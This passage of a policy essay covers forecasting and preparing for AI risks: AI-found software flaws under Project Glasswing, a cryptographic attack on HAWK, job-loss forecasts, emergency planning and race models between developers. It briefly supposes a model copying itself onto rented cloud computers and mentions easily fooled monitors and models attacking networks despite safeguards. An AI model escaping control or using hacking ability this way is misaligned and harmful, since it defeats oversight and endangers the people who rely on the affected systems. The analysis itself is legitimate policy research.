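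The monsoon trial is better evidence than any account of the year-2000 repairs because it compared people who prepared with similar people who did not. No such comparison is possible when everyone prepares. Forecasters can still avoid some confusion by giving two probabilities, one for what will happen if people prepare and one for what will happen if they do not. Otherwise, a good forecaster whose warnings persuade people to prepare will get a bad score.

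False alarms are costly too. Masiwal and colleagues point out that a farmer who plants much too early because of a false forecast may lose the crop, and that farmers with no savings might act only on very high probabilities. The number of false alarms worth tolerating depends on the price of protection. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI forecasting system that raised fewer false alarms was better when protection was expensive, while a rival system was better when protection was cheap compared with the possible loss.

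Studies disagree about how much false alarms reduce later responses:

- Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.
- Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, interviewed people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little effect on whether they left the next time.
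- LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, ran experiments in which people decided whether to treat icy roads. Fewer false alarms made people slightly more willing to follow advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

Frequency may partly explain the difference. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in the period Simmons and Sutter studied were false alarms, while most people receive few evacuation orders. Warnings about dangerous AI would be rare at first, so one mistake might do little harm, but a new warning every few months could have a larger effect. LeClerc and Joslyn's result favours publishing a probability over announcing that a model is "safe" or "dangerous".

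### Which conditions AI meets

Warnings worked best when several conditions held together. The table gives a rough judgement for each hazard.

| Condition | Monsoon | Hurricanes | Year 2000 | Pandemic | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes, the date was certain | Of the type, not the date | No |
| Enough lead time | About 40 days | Days | Years | Years, but little once it began | Unknown |
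| Known remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Clear responsibility | Each farmer | Local and federal officials | Each owner | Many departments | A few developers |
| Preparation pays for whoever does it | Yes | Largely | Largely | Only partly | Only partly |

AI clearly meets only the condition about responsibility, because a handful of companies build the most capable models. Forecasters have begun to build a track record on AI capabilities, but not on loss of control. Developers know how to fix some weaknesses, such as poor security or a monitor that is easy to fool, but not how to ensure that a system far more capable than people will do what its developers intend. A developer also bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, so it lacks the farmer's direct reason to act on a good forecast.

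Narrower warnings about AI can meet more of the conditions. Suppose a developer discloses that its unreleased model can break into a common type of hospital software, and that rival models will probably be able to do the same in four months. Hospitals would know what to repair and by when, and each would benefit from repairing its own systems. This warning is much more like a hurricane forecast, and people would be more likely to act on it than on a general statement that AI may become uncontrollable within a decade.

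## How societies have prepared for AI they could see coming

Something close to the hospital example happened in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and gave some defenders access first. Cryptographers, workers and governments have also had warnings, and their responses have ranged from deciding overnight to doing almost nothing.

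### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Security experts had some notice that AI was getting better at hacking. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. A company that had planned around either trend would have prepared for the right danger but expected it to arrive later than it did.

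Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access (The Tech Outlook, 2026, *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model*). Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

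The partners found flaws easily. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Fixing the flaws was much harder, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, and Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, recorded the count for May.

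| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers fixed about 23 of the reported flaws a week, while the number reported grew by about 150 a week. At that pace, the flaws still open in November would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic stopped looking for new ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the count misses some repairs and includes some false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, some totals fell in November because the company found that many of its reports were duplicates.

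Human labor limited the pace at every stage. Claude models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only about 6,400. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs.

The headline numbers also overstate the danger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Independent tests don't settle that, because they mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, a skill in which Mythos was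 clearly ahead in April.

Companies repaired their own software faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used a weaker public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks this went faster largely because the customers were fixing their own code. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft and Google, disclosed over 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI cautions that part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, though a useful warning should also increase that interest.

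### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. At least one rival, OpenAI, took much less time, releasing GPT-5.5 in the same month as the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos Preview. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

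The public versions of such models have safeguards against misuse. Defenders had more reason to worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the same attack once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It was still well behind the best models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. It gained full control of the target software on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on about 20.

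AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between frontier and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare. It estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for a newer open-weight model. Counting four to seven months from April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would arrive between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests, and AISI did not assume that open models would repeat such a jump.

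In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. That seems too strong, because a few months is enough time for Mozilla to repair a browser and for a hospital to install the new version, though not for a few volunteers to work through hundreds of reports.

The autumn tested these preparations, but the result was unclear. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws announced in widely used software. He thinks this was when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he also takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Nobody can know whether the month would have been much worse or about the same if there had been no Glasswing and Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

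### The HAWK withdrawal and the dispute over cryptography research

Cryptographers have spent a decade preparing for large quantum computers, which nobody has built but which could break many of the methods that protect online payments and messages. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers to propose replacements. It published the first finished standards in 2024 and kept reviewing other candidates, including a digital signature scheme called HAWK.

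HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. A key meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would then take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

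They could act overnight because nobody depended on HAWK yet. NIST reviews candidates to find such weaknesses early. In 2022, for example, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Methods already in use take far longer to replace. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, then common across the internet, was weaker than its designers had intended, yet NIST has given American agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

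In December, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

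In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This is a stronger argument against a pause than against secrecy. If rivals will soon find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly loses time that could be used to develop replacements, while keeping the details secret for some months could still protect people during the repairs. The NSA has mixed interests because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

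A bank that doesn't know which encryption method is weak can't decide what to replace first, but it can still list every place where it uses encryption and redesign its systems so that it can change methods quickly. Both steps would help whether the next threat comes from AI or from a quantum computer.

### Forecast job losses

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Eighteen months later, unemployment was 4.0%. But hiring had stalled, and the country lost 6,000 jobs in November, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). These figures do not refute the forecast, which has several years left to run.

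AI has had little visible effect on layoffs so far. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off around 1.7 million people a month in total. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above trend.

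The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report attributes the gap to companies hiring fewer people, and considers AI only a possible cause. High interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the gap.

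Much of the existing help is designed for layoffs rather than reduced hiring. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and in 2025 New York began asking on its notice form whether automation was a reason. A company that stops recruiting graduates doesn't have to file a notice. The graduates usually can't claim unemployment insurance either, because they haven't recently held a job. If AI reduces hiring before it causes layoffs, officials who watch for layoffs will learn about its effects late.

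Some governments have prepared more broadly. In 2024 Singapore gave citizens aged 40 and over another S$4,000 for training, and it later added a monthly allowance for those who study full time. This could help workers whose jobs disappear for any reason. In January 2026 Britain set a target of teaching AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030, which should help people who keep their jobs and use AI in them more than people whose occupations disappear.

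The benefits of retraining are also uncertain. Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Those who received help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though their advantage shrank during that time. Other industries were hiring while their old ones declined. Retraining may help less if AI affects many office jobs at once, because a displaced accountant could spend two years preparing for an occupation that is shrinking too.

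Organised workers have sometimes acted early. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out, partly to limit studios' use of AI. They won a rule that studios could not require them to use AI. Unlike most office workers, they already had a union and a contract due for renewal.

### Whether forecasts change what people want

Governments are more likely to prepare for job losses if voters ask them to, but forecasts seem to have little effect on voters' demands. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang (2019, *No Rage Against the Machines*) told American workers about automation's current and predicted effects on jobs. The information persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, or make them more supportive of policies to prepare workers.

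Anil Menon and Zhang later tested whether the date matters. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they showed about 2,400 American adults forecasts that AI might transform the economy, some giving the date as 2026 and others as 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people somewhat more worried but hardly changed their support for responses such as retraining or a universal basic income.

These experiments probably understate the effect that years of news could have, since participants read a short text only once. Some participants may also have believed the forecast but still opposed retraining or a basic income. Even so, the results suggest that publishing earlier dates may not be enough to create public demand for preparation. A forecast may be more useful to those who can act on it themselves, such as a company that can repair its own code.

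### Emergency plans and readiness

Governments have become better at watching AI than at responding to an emergency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, used public information up to August 2026 to count how many of 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements of various kinds.

| Arrangement | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
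| Responding to incidents and coordinating emergencies | About 10 |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Limiting what AI systems may do once in use | 5 |

Like the 2019 pandemic rankings, the assessment can't show whether a country would use its plans, and it could also miss secret preparations. Still, the gap between monitoring and joint exercises is wide, and an exercise is often the only way to learn that two agencies each expect the other to take charge.

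Some planning rules exclude the AI risks people worry about most. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that Britain's main security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Officials who expected a loss of control in 2030 would have to wait until 2028 to include it. Two years might be enough time to write a plan, but perhaps not to pass a law or train the people who would carry out the plan.

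To prepare for an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers, a government would need to know who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power officials would have to make the cloud company shut the computers down. It could answer these questions today without deciding how likely the event is.

The answers would also have to fit what companies plan to do. A separate paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies record how they would respond to the same set of scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as a developer relying on a cloud provider that has made no plan to help. Participants might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Companies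 have reason to resist, because written plans would limit their freedom and let regulators know what to expect. But a registry would be a small burden compared with discovering during a crisis that the plans conflict.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, who could see AI progress from the inside, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories, who later numbered 1,386, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

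The letter said that society might need the option to buy time and that the world lacked the tools to do so. It did not call for a slowdown yet, so, as with an if-then commitment, people could sign it without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

The signatures also gave outsiders some information. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Senior people from competing companies are harder for a government to dismiss than one worried researcher. But the signatories are a small minority of the companies' staff, and those who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

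The request has had modest results so far. Trump and Xi agreed two months later to share information about AI dangers, but nothing shows that the letter caused the agreement. Sharing information would help both governments decide whether to slow down, but it would not let either check that the other had slowed down.

### Planning without a forecast

Some researchers think governments should rely much less on predicting what AI will do. Mengesha and colleagues recommend capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use. A "capability" in this sense is something a government can do, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power. The method has four steps:

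1. Planners write a varied set of scenarios, including unlikely ones. Mengesha and colleagues used four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations.
2. They list what a government might need to do, pairing an action with a target.
3. They rate each capability in each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it, and then how effective it would be and what harm it might do.
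4. They choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for instance, favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm.

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. A government could therefore start on both before deciding how likely each danger is. The results are very tentative, because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

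The pilot also suggests that loss of control would be especially hard to manage. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability independently had a 90% chance of being ready, a government would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready. Responses to cyber and biological emergencies could rely more on existing institutions.

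But counting the scenarios in which a measure helps does not remove the need for forecasts. Suppose a government can afford either a coordination centre or a legal power to shut down data centres. The coordination centre would prevent 10% of the harm in every crisis. The shutdown power would prevent half the harm when people lose control of an AI system and none in other crises. The coordination centre helps in more scenarios, but if all crises are equally harmful, the shutdown power is the better choice whenever loss of control makes up more than a fifth of the crises the government expects. If losing control would do ten times as much harm as any other crisis, that threshold falls to about 2%.

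When planners treat every scenario equally, the result also depends on who wrote the list. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American planning exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed its priorities. Their method makes such bias easier to see, but counting each scenario once is still a rough judgement about what matters. The forecast often doesn't need to be precise, though. In the example, the government only has to know whether the chance of loss of control is above or below 2%, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might still agree on that.

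### Resilience and the need for dates

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for preparing without precise forecasts in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

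Project Glasswing partly supports the argument for preparations that don't depend on accurate forecasts. There were too few people to check and repair flaws, and funding open-source maintainers in 2024 would have helped regardless of which company built a model like Mythos or when. Likewise, a bank's ability to change its encryption quickly and a worker's savings and access to training are still useful if a forecast is wrong by three years.

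Resilience is less useful against harm that a society can't recover from. A society can learn from a cyberattack, but it might not get another chance after losing control of a very capable system. Mengesha, who argues for better emergency response, accepts that prevention should come first for existential risks. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence, so they have less reason to expect a disaster of this kind. A reader who thinks such a disaster is more likely should want more prevention than they do.

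Even for ordinary resilience, maintainers with thousands of flaws to repair have to decide which to fix first, and that depends on which ones attackers will soon be able to exploit. Timing also matters, because a hospital can postpone other computer work for four months to repair its systems, but not for four years. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag is useful because it suggests when the repairs have to be finished.

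Regular reviews can partly make up for uncertainty about timing. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that public bodies use rules that would work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and revise them every three or six months. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon will nearly double between quarterly reviews and more than triple between half-yearly ones. An annual review, which is normal for many public bodies, would have to deal with a tenfold increase.

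The case for resilience also includes its own forecast that organisations will change slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Kapoor and his co-authors may well be right about hospitals and courts, but AI companies have been much quicker to use AI in their own research. A reform that takes ten years would come too late if the most dangerous systems arrived in three.

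## How visibility can intensify a race

When a developer's AI progress is visible, its rivals see it, as do governments and funders. A developer that finds a competitor close behind may cut safety work to stay ahead. This race dynamic is the main argument against making capabilities more visible. Bostrom helped build the best-known model of it and cites that model in the footnote that qualifies his own argument for foresight.

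### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

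A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 0.5, team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B has 0.8, and both teams know this. If A took complete precautions, its score would be 0, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.8. B would then expect almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it let A win, so B would race. A has to cut its own safety until B no longer wants to overtake it. If A's lead is Δ, B can win only by choosing a safety level below s_A − Δ, while losing gives it s_A(1 − e). B therefore gives up when

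s_A − Δ ≤ s_A(1 − e), which means s_A ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, A can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 and still win the race. This leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would have done better if B had credibly promised not to race. A's expected payoff would have risen from 0.4 to 1, and B's from 0.2 to 0.5.

If two teams each know only their own capability, the best choice for each is s = c/(1 + e), so A chooses 0.67 whoever its rival is.

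| Capabilities of A and B | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 33% | 60% |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 33% | 0% |

Seeing the rival makes A more reckless when B is close. When B is far behind, A can relax and take every precaution.

### What information does on average

Whether visibility makes the race more dangerous overall depends on how often rivals are close in capability. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by abandoning safety, so when μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to calculate the average chance of disaster with two teams.

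| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability, because a team that learns it is weak has an extra reason to gamble. Without that knowledge, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. With n teams, the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, every team takes complete precautions.

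The comparison between the last two columns is less clear. At maximum enmity, seeing rivals' capabilities never reduces the risk and usually increases it. At an enmity of 0.5, it reduces the risk when μ is below about 1.67 and increases it above that. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μ². If the teams can also see each other's capabilities, they only have to be close in capability for a reckless team to win, which has a probability that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ.

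Bostrom is right that transparency would worsen the race "in expectation" if the alternative is complete ignorance. The 2013 paper could reasonably describe AI researchers as close to such ignorance, because nobody knew then how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now test their own models constantly, so the realistic choice is between the table's last two columns, and whether transparency worsens the race depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

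The number of teams can affect the risk more than what they know about one another. With five teams instead of two, and with enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams can see one another's capabilities.

### What the model leaves out

Several assumptions help produce this result:

- The team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin.
- Teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does later.
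- Teams may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range it comes from, so nobody can badly overestimate the competition.
- Everyone knows exactly how much each cut in safety adds to the risk.

The last assumption rules out the benefit that Bostrom hoped for, because nobody in the model needs a better forecast of the danger. The model also has no government or safety funder that could act on a warning. So it shows that visibility can do harm, but not whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

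In the model, the information also goes only to rivals. If a government learned how close two companies were and kept it secret, the companies' choices would not change. AI companies already know a good deal about one another because they can test a competitor's model on the day it is released and hire the competitor's staff. If more information were published, the public would probably learn a lot and rivals would learn less, except about unreleased models.

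### When later models reverse the result

Small leads don't always decide real races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but added luck. They wrote about two states competing for a powerful military technology, and gave the state with the higher score this chance of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m · d))

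Here d is the difference between the two scores, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably the side with the higher score wins. If m is 0, each side has an equal chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

Below a certain level of decisiveness (m), a race in which both sides know everything is safer than one in which each knows only its own capability. In the model's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the ranking changes when m is 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. Visibility is therefore harmful in this example only if modest leads win fairly reliably. When luck matters more, two close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and a laggard that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

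It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Several companies sell similar models and none has taken the whole market, which suggests that ordinary commercial competition is not very decisive. The race could be much more decisive near the point where AI takes over AI research, if a lead of a few weeks then grew by itself.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect decisiveness to rise as the path to a technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Funding then rose sharply, and the bomb project later carried out its first test even though some of its scientists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This complicates the case for visibility.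 AI progress is easiest to forecast under the same conditions that make a race more decisive, so good forecasts may be available when it is most dangerous for rivals to have them.

A close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can either deploy a technology at once or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the states are bitter enemies, a capable one that is slightly behind may deploy too early, and the shared risk can fall if it catches up. Judging how dangerous a race is therefore requires knowing how much the rivals fear each other's success, as well as the size of the gap between them.

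### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Competitors who choose only once cannot use information about each other's later moves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

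A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. If new models stay hidden for a time L, and safety research advances at a fraction g of top speed, that lead is

L · (1 − g)

Suppose research done safely moves at half of top speed and models stay hidden for four months, roughly the upper estimate of the gap between Anthropic having a model internally and releasing it publicly. A firm that cheated would gain two months' worth of full-speed work before its rival could respond. Shortening the delay makes cheating less attractive.

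Visibility matters only at intermediate levels of risk in this model. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race regardless of what they can see, and when the risk is high enough, they can sustain pacing regardless of the delay. In between, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short. Even then, pacing is not guaranteed, because a firm that expects its rival to race may still do best by racing too. The model assumes that a hidden AI model poses no danger until the firm deploys it, so it leaves out accidents with AI models that only staff use.

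The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described preferences much like those of the two firms discussed above. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin*, which examines firms that cannot restart once they stop.

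If such firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to respond promptly. But moderately faster detection can make things worse. If each firm is fairly sure, but not certain, that its rival is sensible enough to stop, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, since it will soon find out. When both wait, neither stops early. Even faster detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to follow almost at once. The effects of partial visibility may therefore be a poor guide to those of full visibility.

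### People in an experimental race

There is a little evidence about how people behave when they can see a competitor. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. Each unsafe choice moved her a step and a half and paid more, but it also increased her chance of a costly setback if she won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

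In an analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe move by a player's rival raised the odds that the player would make an unsafe move in the next round by roughly 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers had also predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

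This fits the worry that people cut corners when they see a rival getting ahead. It is equally good evidence that people show restraint when they see a rival do so, since players were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed. Every player could also see their rival, so nobody knows how the same people would have behaved if they couldn't. And the setback hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

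### The missile gap and Sputnik

The Cold War provides examples for both sides of the argument. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed missile gap. The United States quickly built up its own missile force.

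The missile gap was in America's favour. Photographs from the first American spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers by September 1961. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union had four missiles at that time and the United States had 40. Reliable information in 1958 would have removed the main public reason for hurrying.

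This is the best historical argument for visibility. The race models cannot represent it properly because the competitors in them never badly misjudge each other's likely strength. An AI company or government that overestimates a rival could make the same mistake. Even a company with a large lead might skip safety tests if it thought it was behind.

However, better information didn't end the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, most of them built after it learned the truth. By then the programmes had contractors and supporters in Congress. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead his country was, and some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The Manhattan Project had also continued after the fear behind it proved wrong. American investigators found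 in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but only one of the project's scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Visible success can also start a race. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957. President Eisenhower had put little priority on launching an American satellite quickly, but he changed course after Sputnik, and the United States launched one in January 1958 after a failed attempt in December. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race. Secrecy may have helped prevent one, but few of South Africa's neighbours could have built such weapons anyway.

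These cases are only loosely comparable with AI. The missile race was mostly about producing more of an existing weapon, and its main dangers were war and wasted money. In an AI race, developing the technology could itself cause the disaster. But the missile gap suggests that correcting a mistaken belief about a rival's lead helps most before a programme has acquired money and supporters, which the AI industry has had for some time.

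### Whether visible AI progress attracts money and rivals

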